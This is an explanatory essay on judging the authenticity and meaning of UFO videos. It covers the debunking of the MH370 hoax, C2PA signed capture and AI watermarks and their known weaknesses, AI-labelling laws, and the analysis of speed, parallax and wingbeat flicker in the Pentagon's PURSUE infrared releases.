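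In the Metabunk thread *Alleged Flight MH370 UFO Teleportation Videos [Hoax]*, one member saw two cloud layers thousands of feet apart that did not move against each other. Footage from a moving satellite should show parallax, the apparent movement of an object against its background as the observer moves. Satellites travel at 8 to 10 kilometres a second, according to the thread, and one member concluded that the clouds were a still picture.

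The conclusion was right, but the argument depends on the satellite's orbit. From a satellite 500 kilometres up, moving at 8 kilometres a second, a layer 3 kilometres above another would appear to shift relative to it by about 480 metres in ten seconds (80 × 3 / 500 kilometres). From 36,000 kilometres up, at 2 kilometres a second, the shift would be less than 2 metres, too small to notice.

The decisive evidence against the video said to show flight MH370 vanishing came on 7 December 2023 from a visual effects artist who suspected that the background was a still picture. The artist searched textures.com, which supplies background images, and wrote on Reddit that the first match took about 20 minutes to find. Thompson (2024) repeated the comparison for Lead Stories in *Video Does NOT Show Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 Vanishing In 2014*. The hoaxer had mirrored the photographs, so Thompson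 flipped the stock pictures, corrected the stretching in a Facebook copy of the clip, and found that the clouds lined up. The photographer, Jonas De Ro, took the pictures from a plane near Mount Fuji in 2012, according to a webcomic's site. The Quint, an Indian news outlet, also reports De Ro's account that he took them in Japan in 2012.

Clouds that De Ro photographed over Japan in 2012 can't have surrounded an airliner in 2014. The photographs match only the satellite clip, but defenders argue that the two clips agree closely, and by that reasoning the thermal clip is fake too. The discovery came nine and a half years after the first upload, but only about four months after large numbers of people began to examine the clips. 4orbs dates the stock-photograph claim to August 2023, but the date of the Reddit post contradicts this.

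4orbs also counts 14 technical "indicators" that are consistent with genuine military footage. A careful animator would aim for most of these, so each is nearly as likely in a good fake as in real footage. Even if each one favoured authenticity by a factor of 1.2, and all were independent, together they would multiply the odds of authenticity by only about 13. The true factor is lower because one careful animator could produce all 14, and an exact match to an older photograph outweighs it.

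Some defenders replied that De Ro's 19 raw files, which hold the sensor's readings before the camera processes them, were forged. They pointed to an empty band in the brightness data, between black and the darkest part of the picture, which they thought real sensor noise should fill. Adams answers in *Dead Zone Gallery* that noise spreads the data around the scene's actual brightness and doesn't extend it down to black. In De Ro's brightest pictures, the gap is about 58 times the typical size of the sensor's read noise. Adams also found the same gap in 343 raw cloud photographs from two other collections.

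People could settle that dispute because De Ro had original files to examine. The clips' defenders have never produced an original file, even though someone offered $100,000 for the original footage in November 2023. Blaze Media's *'Directed beam teleportation'* (2026) reports that the best-known promoter, Ashton Forbes, was still alleging a cover-up in May 2026.

The hoaxer's mistake was to use a photograph that other people could buy or download. Someone making the clips today could generate the clouds, and no stock library would contain a match.

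### Clips that give investigators nothing to check

Passing a check is evidence that a clip is genuine only if fakes fail that check more often than genuine clips do. If every genuine clip passes but only one fake in five passes, a pass multiplies the odds that the clip is genuine by 5. A check that investigators can't carry out leaves the odds unchanged.

Most of the checks need something from the person who filmed. The noise comparison needs the camera, the metadata check needs the original file, and sky records are of little use without a place and time. An anonymous ten-second clip of a light in a dark sky comes with none of these, and it shows no shadows or buildings to check. None of the checks could reveal that such a clip was fake, so finding no problems is not evidence that it is real.

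A named witness who supplies the phone, the original file, the exact spot and the time gives investigators several chances to catch a lie. If the clip passed three independent checks, each multiplying the odds that it is genuine by 5, those odds would rise by a factor of 125. The real factor would be lower, because a hoaxer who prepares for one check will probably prepare for the others, but it would still be far above 1. The witness also has a reputation to lose and could be prosecuted for lying in court.

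Members of Metabunk drew similar conclusions in *AI videos are getting very good. How do we detect their trickery?*. One wrote that video evidence now "needs to come from reputable and known sources". Another had seen an unsourced clip of a large blob crossing Saturn and listed possible checks, including the angle of the planet's rings, satellite passes and the telescope's optics. The member asked "why bother?", since the checks would take hours and a hoaxer could have added the blob to real footage in moments. An investigator can reasonably leave such a clip unexamined until its poster says who filmed it, where and when. The clip may still be real, and an honest witness can reverse that decision by supplying the original file.

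## How signed recordings and watermarks show where a file came from

An original file is stronger evidence if the camera digitally signed it when taking the picture. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata, but changing a signed record creates a mismatch that software can detect. The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Apps display these records as Content Credentials. Companies that run AI generators can also hide a watermark, a signal that matching software recognises, in the images and video they produce. A valid signed record is evidence that a recording is genuine, and a watermark can reveal that one was generated, but a clip with neither could be genuine or generated.

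### How a camera signs a picture

A hash is a number that software computes from a file, and changing the file almost always changes the hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, with brightness values of 200, 13, 77 and 45. A toy hash multiplies these by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds up the results and keeps the last two digits. The total is 637, so the hash is 37. If someone changes the third pixel from 77 to 78, the total becomes 640 and the hash becomes 40.

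The camera then signs the hash. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the secret key is 107 and the public key is the pair 3 and 187. The camera raises 37 to the power of 107, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 126, as the signature. Anyone can cube 126, divide by 187 and get a remainder of 37, which matches the original picture's hash but not the altered one's. To make the altered picture pass this check, a forger would need a signature for 40, and making one requires the secret key.

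Real systems use much larger numbers. Two unrelated pictures share a toy hash about 1 time in 100. C2PA's plain-language guide gives SHA2-256 as an example of a suitable hash, and it has about 10^77 possible values. Anyone who notices that 187 is 11 × 17 can work out the toy system's secret key, but real keys are far too long to work out this way.

The technical standard itself, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes what happens when someone takes a photograph with a camera or phone that supports it:

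1. The camera computes one or more hashes from the picture.
2. It writes a set of statements, known as assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and the hashes.
3. It lists the assertions in a single document, the claim, and signs the claim with its secret key.
4. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the picture file.

Every record needs at least two assertions (C2PA, 2025). One holds the hash that ties the record to the file, and the other lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Under C2PA's guidance for developers, the record of a newly created file must also include its type of source. AI generators therefore use the same format as cameras, and a generated picture can carry a valid record that identifies it as generated.

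The claim includes hashes of the assertions, so changing the signed date breaks the record just as changing a pixel does. The manufacturer decides which other details to include. Nikon's online manual lists the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Location is optional, and how far to trust it depends on who signed it, according to the *Frequently-asked questions* of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group Adobe founded to promote the standard. The May 2025 version of the standard allows the hash to skip the parts of a file that hold ordinary metadata, so an investigator should take the date from the signed record even when the ordinary metadata also gives one.

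If the photographer edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new record and keeps the earlier one. A saucer pasted into a landscape would then appear in the history as a separate component. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the crop goes unrecorded and the old hash no longer matches, but a second program can still sign the cropped version. C2PA's guide says that the new signer then implicitly vouches for the crop. The value of the history therefore depends on the most recent signer, who may not be the camera maker.

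### How software checks the record

Checking software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one and uses the public key to test the signature. If both checks pass, someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. The software then reads the certificate, in which a certificate authority (a company that vouches for keys) confirms that the key belongs to a particular product. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. Manufacturers must show that their products meet C2PA's security requirements, and the certificate records the level of security that a product reached.

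The basic record identifies a device or program, not a person. An extension lets publishers add their own identity. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, advises news organisations to remove the original record before publication and sign the file themselves. This protects sources whose name or location might be in the camera's record. A witness who fears ridicule could likewise give the signed original to a newspaper, which would check it and publish its own signed copy. Readers would then be relying on the newspaper's checks, because the published copy would no longer contain the camera's signature.

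Certificates expire, so a signer can also get a time-stamp from a trusted outside service, proving that the file existed by a certain time. A camera without an internet connection can sign first and add the time-stamp later. The time-stamp is better evidence than the camera's own clock, which the owner may be able to set. It gives only the latest possible date of the recording, but that is enough to refute some false captions. If the video of red lights that people linked to the suspected drone incident at RAF Lakenheath had carried a time-stamp from its first upload, the time-stamp would have shown that the video was older than the incident.

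Even a complete and valid record doesn't show that the content is true, as C2PA acknowledges in its guide. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify media, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also write that a valid record can support a file's chain of custody without establishing that the event shown took place.

### How a watermark differs

A signed record is stored separately from an image's pixels, so it is lost when someone copies only the pixels. A watermark is embedded in the pixels themselves. Google adds the best-known watermark, SynthID, to the output of its image models, and OpenAI has adopted it too, alongside C2PA records.

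A watermark can be invisible to people but detectable by software. In a simplified version, the generator has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and it brightens or darkens each pixel to match. The average change is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for a viewer to see. The detector measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, multiplies that difference by the pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. If a typical difference is 10, the average over a million pixels will usually be within about 0.01 of zero (10 divided by the square root of a million). In a marked picture, the average is about 0.1, ten times as far from zero.

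The same arithmetic shows why marks are harder to detect in small copies. With only 10,000 pixels left, the average varies by about 0.1 by chance, so the mark no longer stands out. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, and Google designed it to survive ordinary changes to a picture, but its result is also statistical. IPTC warns that detectors for all current watermarks can miss a mark or report one in a file that has none.

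In July 2026 Google's watermark detector helped to debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026). Finding a watermark shows that a particular company's tool produced or altered the file, which is more specific than a general detector's score. But an honest witness who brightens a genuine clip with an AI tool may also add a watermark, so an investigator who finds one should still ask for the original.

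People who want to deceive can try to get around a watermark. Wu and colleagues cite research from August 2026 that stripped watermarks from generated images. Companies keep their watermarking methods secret because publishing the details would help people defeat the watermarks. Adobe published its system, TrustMark, and IPTC says TrustMark can therefore protect only against accidental loss.

A watermark can also be a backup for a signed record. The signer hides an identifying number in the picture and stores a copy of the record in an online database. If the record disappears from the file, software can read the number and look up the copy. Software can also search the database by fingerprint, a summary of what the picture looks like. Because this search also returns near matches, C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

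### What a missing signal is worth

Signed records often disappear by accident. Shrinking or recompressing a video changes its data, so the hash no longer matches, and many platforms also discard the record. Ali found that X, for example, strips signed data from uploaded images. LinkedIn displays a "cr" symbol on images with valid credentials but removes the data from the copy users see, so they can't download the picture and check it themselves.

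Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal as the chance that software can still recover it after the changes a file typically goes through. Let m be the share of convincing fakes that come from generators with a watermark, and d the durability of the watermark. The share of fakes in which a detector finds no watermark is then

1 − m × d

Suppose that half of fakes start with a watermark and 90% of those watermarks survive. A detector would then find no watermark in 55% of fakes and in almost every genuine clip, so finding none would multiply the odds that a clip is genuine by about 1.8 (1 / 0.55), roughly as much as one viewer's opinion would. Hoaxers who know about watermarks will choose a generator that doesn't add one, and people who run a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. If only 5% of fakes start with a watermark, the factor falls to 1.05.

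The same reasoning applies to signed records. Suppose 2% of genuine clips reach an investigator with a valid camera record, and 1 in 10,000 fakes do too. Finding a record would then multiply the odds that a clip is genuine by 200, while finding none would multiply them by about 0.98, barely changing them.

This could change if signing became normal. If 80% of genuine clips arrived with a valid record, the odds that a clip without one was genuine would fall to about a fifth of what they were. IPTC hopes that people will come to treat a missing record as a warning sign. C2PA's guide is more cautious. Its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe", and it says the standard isn't meant to create a second class of media. That caution makes sense while so many phones don't sign recordings and so many platforms strip the record.

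### Valid signatures on false pictures

A camera that signs its photos signs whatever reaches its sensor. If someone photographs a screen showing a generated picture, the camera produces a valid record of a photograph taken at that time, with nothing to indicate that the subject was an image. The Content Authenticity Initiative says so in its FAQ.

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, some Sony cameras record additional information that helps to distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a flat picture on a screen. This makes it harder to pass off a photograph of a screen as a real scene, but a model saucer on a thread is three-dimensional and should pass. The check will probably help little with a light in an empty sky, because everything in such a picture is too far away to show depth. Sony also says its reports verify how a photograph was made, not whether it shows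 what people claim.

Faults in the camera are more serious, because they can let someone sign a picture that the camera never took. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6III camera that added the company's first signing service. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in one of the shooting modes that let the Z6III sign a picture taken on another camera that lacked the service. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported.

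Over the next few weeks Horshack got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner. Nikon then told its users that it would invalidate every certificate issued before the suspension, and that they could no longer use the credentials on those pictures as proof of provenance. If an honest photographer had taken a genuine picture of something strange in the sky during that time, its signature would no longer prove where it came from either.

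The withdrawn certificates also kept working in practice. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service. The available verification tools also did not check by default whether the issuer had withdrawn a certificate. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. An investigator who gets a "valid" result should therefore find out whether the software checked for withdrawn certificates. Nikon's service was still switched off in late August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

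Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, reports that people can also get Android phones to give valid credentials to images that no camera took. Buchanan used Google's Pixel Camera app because it holds C2PA's highest current security rating. The article includes an AI-generated image with a valid Pixel record and links to a video that YouTube wrongly described as captured with a camera. Buchanan argues that updates can't realistically remove the weakness from existing phones because it is partly in the hardware.

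These failures make a valid record weaker evidence, but not worthless. In the example above, a record found on 1 in 10,000 fakes multiplied the odds by 200. If a known weakness raised that rate to 1 in 1,000, the factor would be 20. Valid records lose the most value on sensational clips, because people who fake them have the most reason to exploit such weaknesses.

### Which devices and platforms take part

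By the end of 2026 several major manufacturers offer signed capture, but mostly for still photographs and often only for professionals or paying customers.

| Maker | What it signs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pictures from Pixel phones | Buchanan's forged records passed as genuine |
| Apple | Photographs taken in a special mode on the iPhone 18 Pro | Uses Apple's own signature, not a C2PA one |
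| Samsung | Images edited with AI on the Galaxy S25 | Marks the AI edit, and does not certify ordinary photographs |
| Sony | Stills from some Alpha and FX cameras, and video from the PXW-Z300 camcorder | Photographers need a yearly licence |
| Canon | Pictures from the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | For news organisations |
| Leica | Pictures from some high-end cameras | Uses an older version of the standard |
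| Nikon | Nothing at present | Service suspended since September 2025 |

According to *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (Pageau, 2026), Sony opened its system to ordinary photographers only at the start of December. The licence costs $24.99 a year, and according to Sony's page, the service does not support video. This is a serious gap for UFO reports, which tend to come with video. A passer-by is also unlikely to have bought a signing licence in advance.

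Apple announced its version, Reference Image, in September 2026. Apple promises that it will be easy to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", as quoted in Sam Gregory's *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). WITNESS, the human rights group Gregory belongs to, started building its own tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people claimed that real footage from conflicts such as Syria's was fake. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the sensor data, and Apple's servers then turn it into a finished picture signed by Apple. Developers who discussed the design pointed out that someone could still photograph a screen, and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's servers.

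AI generators have adopted signed records more widely than cameras have. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach C2PA records to AI-generated content. TikTok reads these records on upload and labels the post as AI-generated. YouTube can show that a video was "captured with a camera", and in May 2026 it also began labelling videos that it detects as synthetic when the uploader hasn't disclosed it. But IPTC notes that most people still don't see these records unless they install a browser extension or use a site such as LinkedIn that displays them. A witness can best preserve the evidence by keeping the original file and giving it directly to an investigator, since a link to a post may lead only to a copy without its record.

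### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and requires those who publish deepfakes in the course of their work to disclose them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, as Wu and colleagues note. In June, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. IPTC says that the code recommends using watermarks and C2PA records together.

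California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in a file and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give buyers the option to include a hidden record of capture in their photos and recordings.

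The platform rule could matter most for recordings of strange events, because it protects records that support genuine clips as well as those that expose fakes. The rules for generators will catch careless hoaxers and people who never meant to deceive. The EU's duty to disclose doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, such as making a fake UFO video as a hobby. The company behind the generator still has to mark its output, but a determined hoaxer can use an old downloaded model that adds no mark.

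Labels that disclose how a clip was made also don't establish whether its claims are true. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which Chinese authorities detained the person who published a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that never happened, even though the post carried an AI label.

### A signed clip of a hovering disc

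Suppose a witness films a bright disc above a reservoir for twenty seconds on a phone that signs video. The witness gives the original file to an investigator, who finds an intact hash, a valid signature and a certificate that the issuer hasn't withdrawn. The record includes the date and time, and a time-stamp from an outside service shows that the file existed within five minutes of filming. The investigator can use these results to sort the possible explanations.

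| Possible explanation | Does the signed record rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Someone generated the whole clip from a prompt | Yes, unless someone forged the record |
| Someone added the disc to real footage afterwards | Yes, with the same exception, because any edit breaks the hash or appears in the history |
| Someone made the clip days later, after hearing other reports | Yes, because the time-stamp is earlier |
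| The phone filmed a generated clip on a screen | No, unless the device has a reliable check for depth |
| The disc was a model on a string | No |
| The disc was a balloon, a drone or an aircraft | No |
| The disc was a secret aircraft or an alien craft | No |

The record leaves the investigator with roughly the problems of a film from before generative models, plus the risks of a forged record and a filmed screen. The figures from the worked example show how much difference this makes. There, cheap generators raised the chance of a convincing false recording from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and belief in a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 fell from 83% to 5%. Suppose that the phones of honest witnesses and hoaxers all sign what they film, and let s be the share of generated fakes that somehow obtain a valid record. The likelihood ratio of a signed clip is then

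0.5 / (0.0001 + 0.0099 × s)

If s is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is about 4,500, and belief in the claim returns to 82%. If one generated fake in ten gets through, perhaps because hoaxers learn to film a screen convincingly, the ratio is about 460 and belief reaches only 31%. Signing can restore nearly all the weight this kind of evidence lost to generators, but only if convincingly filmed screens and forged records stay rare.

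A signature adds much less support to a claim of an alien landing. With prior odds of 1 to 1 billion, even the better of these two ratios raises the odds to only about 1 in 220,000, because the remaining 1 in 10,000 consists of hoaxes and mistakes that involve a real object and a real camera. A signature doesn't show how large the disc was or how far away. If Paul Trent's camera had signed his pictures in 1950, the signatures would have been equally valid whether he had photographed a small model on a thread or a large craft far away.

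## Why authentic military videos still leave objects unidentified

Military cameras have the same limitation as Paul Trent's. Between May and November 2026, the US government published well over 100 videos of objects it had not identified, most of them infrared footage from military aircraft. Their official origin makes AI fakery unlikely, so they show what a recording can establish once its authenticity is mostly settled. Scientists who studied the first 112 videos could not work out the true speed of any of the objects.

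### What the government released

On 19 February 2026 President Donald Trump announced that he would direct federal departments to release files on alien life and UFOs, now officially called unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) runs the resulting programme, the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE).

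The releases began on 8 May 2026, according to the official page for the files, the Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE)* (2026). *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2026) puts the start in late 2025, but that must be wrong, because the president did not announce the plan until February 2026. *Three More Military UFO Videos Declassified by Trump Admin* (Bickerton, 2026) also counts eight releases starting on 8 May.

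| Release | Date in 2026 | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 May | 162 files, including 27 sensor videos |
| 2 | 22 May | 50 sensor videos |
| 3 | 12 June | No sensor videos |
| 4 | 10 July | 40 files, including 19 sensor videos |
| 5 | August | 16 sensor videos |
| 6 | 18 September | A clip of six objects with a reported speed of 480 mph |
| 7 | 23 October | Federal agents' account of a triangular craft |
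| 8 | 20 November | Three videos from the Middle East and a radar analysis |

The sensor video counts come from Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's catalogue. OPB's *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* (2026) reports that the first release had 162 files in total and also contained old State Department cables and FBI documents.

All the cases in the collection are "unresolved", which means that the government could not say definitely what the objects were, not that investigators had ruled out ordinary explanations. When the Department of War announced the first release, it warned that many of the materials had not yet been analysed to resolve the anomalies. The department reports solved cases separately, so the collection leaves out sightings that turned out to be balloons or birds. It would therefore fill up with footage too poor to identify even if every object were ordinary.

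AI clips such as the flying octopus circulated alongside the releases but were not part of them. Some official files do contain AI-generated pictures. The Department of War's *DOW UAP D078 Notional Map Western United States Event*, which illustrates sightings by federal agents in October 2023, includes a note that all its images came from the AI site genai.mil. Another file contains nine FBI images of a black triangle over a landscape. Novak (2026) notes in *'Absolute Acoustic Silence'* that the FBI didn't indicate in its report whether they are photographs or artistic renditions.

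Not all the videos are original recordings, either. A clip of "cold orbs" in the fifth release is a phone recording of an infrared display aboard a gunship, according to Scientific American's *Latest Pentagon UFO files release includes video of mysterious ‘cold orbs’*. An official source is good evidence that a file records a real event, but an investigator still has to ask what happened to the file before its release.

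### Why a video does not show how fast something moved

An insect near the lens and a jet on the horizon can cross a picture at the same rate. What an analyst can measure is how quickly the direction from the camera to the object changes, known as the angular rate:

ω = (pixels per frame × frames per second) / k

Here k is the number of pixels that cover one radian, an angle of about 57 degrees. The object's speed across the line of sight is then

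speed = ω × R

where R is the range, the distance from the camera to the object. This speed is relative to the aircraft carrying the camera, and it leaves out any movement straight towards or away from the camera. To find the object's speed over the ground, the analyst also needs the aircraft's own velocity and the rate at which the range is changing.

Haqq-Misra of the research institute Blue Marble Space and Kopparapu of NASA looked for these quantities in all 112 clips from the first five releases. None of the clips gives the range or the aircraft's velocity, and black boxes cover most of the readings on the displays. In 33 clips the camera also followed the object throughout, so the object stays near the centre of the frame however fast it is going.

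PR113, an infrared clip from the western United States in 1996, comes closest to giving a speed. A small dark object crosses the picture and is directly visible in only four frames. A scale numbered from 5 to 35 runs across the picture. If the numbers are degrees below the horizontal, as Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu assume, k is about 2,030 pixels per radian. The object moves 142 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, so its angular rate is 142 × 30 / 2,030, or 2.10 radians per second. Its image is about 25 pixels wide, which gives its width at any assumed range.

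| Assumed range | Speed across the line of sight | Width of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 21 m/s | 12 cm |
| 100 m | 210 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 1 km | 2,100 m/s | 12 m |
| 3 km | 6,300 m/s | 37 m |

At 10 metres the object could be a small bird. At 1 kilometre it would be a craft the size of a small aircraft, moving at about six times the speed of sound. That speed is relative to the aircraft filming it, so the object may not have been moving at all. If the filming aircraft was flying at 100 metres per second, a stationary balloon about 60 centimetres wide and some 48 metres away would have crossed the picture in the same way.

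All these objects would produce the same four frames, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1. A small, near object is still much the better guess, because people already know that birds and balloons are common and 12-metre craft flying at six times the speed of sound are not.

Even the figure of 2.10 is uncertain, because somebody digitally altered the footage before it reached the Navy's UAP task force, according to AARO's *DOW-UAP-PR113, Unresolved UAP Report, Western United States, 1996* (2026). AARO, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, is the Pentagon office that investigates UAP reports. It doesn't specify the alteration, but notes that most of the three-minute file consists of repeats, slower playback and a frozen frame. If someone had also changed the playback speed of the first pass, the angular rate would be wrong.

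A familiar object in the picture can sometimes help limit estimates of an unidentified object's speed. In clip PR149, from the Middle East in 2023, something small crosses the view above a cargo ship of a type about 150 to 200 metres long. It covers about two-thirds of the ship's length every second, which would be 99 to 132 metres per second if it were as far away as the ship. It was probably nearer to the camera, and therefore slower. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu conclude that it was not supersonic relative to the aircraft. This limit applies only to movement across the line of sight, so it would not rule out a faster object flying almost straight at the camera. The object could also have been 8 centimetres wide and moving at 12 metres per second.

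### Parallax and the "Go Fast" video

Parallax, which a Metabunk member found missing from the clouds in the MH370 clip, can also make a motionless object seem to race over the sea when an aircraft's camera films it. Suppose an aircraft flies at height H towards an object that hangs still at height h, and a camera looks down at the object with the sea behind it. The point of the sea directly behind the object slides back towards the aircraft at a speed of

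aircraft's speed × h / (H − h)

A stationary object halfway between the sea and the aircraft filming it seems to cross the water at the aircraft's own speed, in the opposite direction. At three-quarters of the aircraft's height, it seems to move three times as fast as the aircraft, and at nine-tenths, nine times as fast.

The best-known example is the Navy's 2015 "Go Fast" video, in which an object seems to skim the sea at great speed. The Navy released the clip with its display readings visible, including the camera's direction and the range. AARO read the camera's angles frame by frame and calculated that the object was far above the water and moving at about the speed of the wind. A hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2024) lists Go Fast among three resolved cases that AARO was about to present. "Resolved" here means that the object's movement needs no unusual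 explanation. The movement would fit a balloon, but the calculation doesn't identify the object.

### Six objects reported at 480 mph

The sixth PURSUE release included PR135, a minute of infrared video from a military aircraft over the northern Persian Gulf on the night of 29 July 2025. The crew reported six small spherical objects flying at an estimated 480 mph and "frequently changing direction". In October 2026, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues proposed in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* that the objects were birds. Their co-authors include Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society and Abraham Loeb of Harvard's Galileo Project, which searches for physical traces of alien technology.

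Haqq-Misra and colleagues used a measurement that doesn't require knowing how far away the objects were. A flapping wing changes the area that a bird presents to the camera, so its image brightens and dims at the rate of the wingbeat, whether the bird is 100 metres away or 5 kilometres. They measured the brightness of all six objects in every frame for five seconds. Each object flickered steadily at between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second (Hz), and its brightness varied by 12–26% around its average. Birds in cruising flight beat their wings at rates from about 2.5 Hz to more than 10 Hz.

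Video compression could have caused such a flicker because it treats frames in a pattern that repeats every fourth frame, or 7.49 times a second, which is in the middle of the measured range. To test this, the researchers added six dots of constant brightness to the footage, moved them at the same speeds as the real objects and compressed the result with the same settings. The dots flickered by only 0.7–1.7%. Ten faulty bright pixels on the sensor flickered most strongly at 1.5–3.3 Hz, well below the objects' rates. A fault in the video would also have made all six objects flicker together, but they flickered out of step with one another, mostly at different rates.

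The researchers then applied the method to known flying animals, using the Galileo Project's infrared cameras near Las Vegas. Five animals flickered at 3.4–10.0 Hz.

A stray rhythm would often match birds by chance, because the bird range of 2.5 to 10 Hz takes up 60% of the 1.5 to 14 Hz range searched. The stronger evidence is that each of the six objects kept its own steady rhythm, while the planted dots did not.

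The researchers also had to account for the reported speed. The opening seconds show a small island with a tower. The researchers matched its buildings and pier to a map of Qaruh Island, off Kuwait, which gave them a scale and the camera's angle. Measured against the sea, the group moved south-east at about 665 mph, in the same direction as the crew's estimate but even faster. The aircraft was heading north-west, so parallax would produce motion in this direction.

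They also estimated the aircraft's height, which the published report conceals, at 5.8 kilometres, based on how the group's movement down the screen sped up. The aircraft's speed at that height would have been about 83 metres per second. Parallax would make a motionless object at 78% of the aircraft's height appear to move at 83 × 0.78 / 0.22, or about 294 metres per second (nearly 660 mph). Slowly flying birds at about 4.6 kilometres would therefore have appeared to move as fast as the objects did. At that distance, each object would be at most 27 centimetres across. Parallax can't produce the changes of direction, but the camera's turns to follow the group can, because each turn would move all six objects on the screen at once.

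### What could refute the bird explanation

The height is the weakest part of the argument, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge. Most birds migrating at night fly much lower than 4.6 kilometres, though tracked godwits have reached nearly 6 kilometres and a great snipe 8.7. The local seabirds are also an imperfect match. Terns nest on the island, but they beat their wings at only 3.3–4.5 Hz, so each wingbeat would have to brighten the image twice. Their wings are also more than twice as long as the 27-centimetre limit allows, unless the birds were flying almost directly across the camera's view. Swallows match the size and rhythm better.

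The estimate of the aircraft's height assumes that the objects flew steadily for three seconds. If they did, their downward acceleration on the screen should have been almost the same in both halves of the crossing, but it was 2.3 pixels per second squared in one half and 8.3 in the other. A separate estimate, based on how quickly the island grew on the screen, agrees with the original figure but could be off by about a fifth.

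The military may hold records that would test the explanation directly:

- **Range.** If a measurement put the objects close to the sea, they really were moving at about 665 mph and can't have been birds.
- **Altitude of the aircraft.** A recorded height well above 5.8 kilometres would put the birds even higher, where few species fly.
- **Display setting.** An infrared display can show either hot or cold things as bright, and a black box covers the setting. The island's tower looks dark although the air around it was warmer than the sea, so cold things were probably bright. That makes the objects colder than the water, as birds at 4.6 kilometres would be. With the opposite setting they would have been warmer than a sea at 33 °C, which would count heavily against birds at that height.
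- **Original frames.** The published video has about 30 frames a second, so a flicker of 22 or 23 Hz, perhaps from a propeller, would look like one of 7 or 8 Hz. Footage with a higher frame rate, if it exists, could tell them apart.

A small flock of birds is the most probable explanation, but without these records, fast objects far from the aircraft remain possible. There would have to be six of them, flying together and each flickering steadily at its own rate for some reason other than beating wings.

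Haqq-Misra and colleagues have since extended the method to the eighth release, and they report similar flickers in 27 objects across 12 other PURSUE videos. Seventeen of the objects passed a stricter test against random noise, and the researchers treat the other ten only as candidates. One of the seventeen appears in a 2023 clip from the eighth release, where Bickerton describes a small object that seems to change direction rapidly several times. These are single measurements without an island to give the scale, so they are weaker evidence for birds than the PR135 analysis.

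### The case that something anomalous remains

Some people who have studied the videos see instant acceleration and hypersonic flight in them. The clips can't demonstrate either without the distance to the object, but believers don't rely only on the clips. A hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) quotes the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster on phenomena, witnessed by several people, that are "inexplicable by the science available to us". It also quotes Karl Nell, an Army colonel who served on a federal UAP task force, as saying that "nonhuman intelligence exists".

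The releases also include military and police accounts of strange behaviour. AARO's *DOW-UAP-PR112, Unresolved UAP Report, Eastern United States, 2019* links a 20-second infrared clip to a Navy debrief that describes unusual flight characteristics. In Novak's account of the triangular craft, federal agents saw a silent, matt-black object with a wingspan of 13 to 15 feet rise, hover for about twenty seconds and then immediately speed off into a canyon. A witness compared it to a delta-wing drone. This account rests almost entirely on testimony, because the agents' equipment recorded no interference or unusual readings and the pictures are the nine FBI images that may not be photographs.

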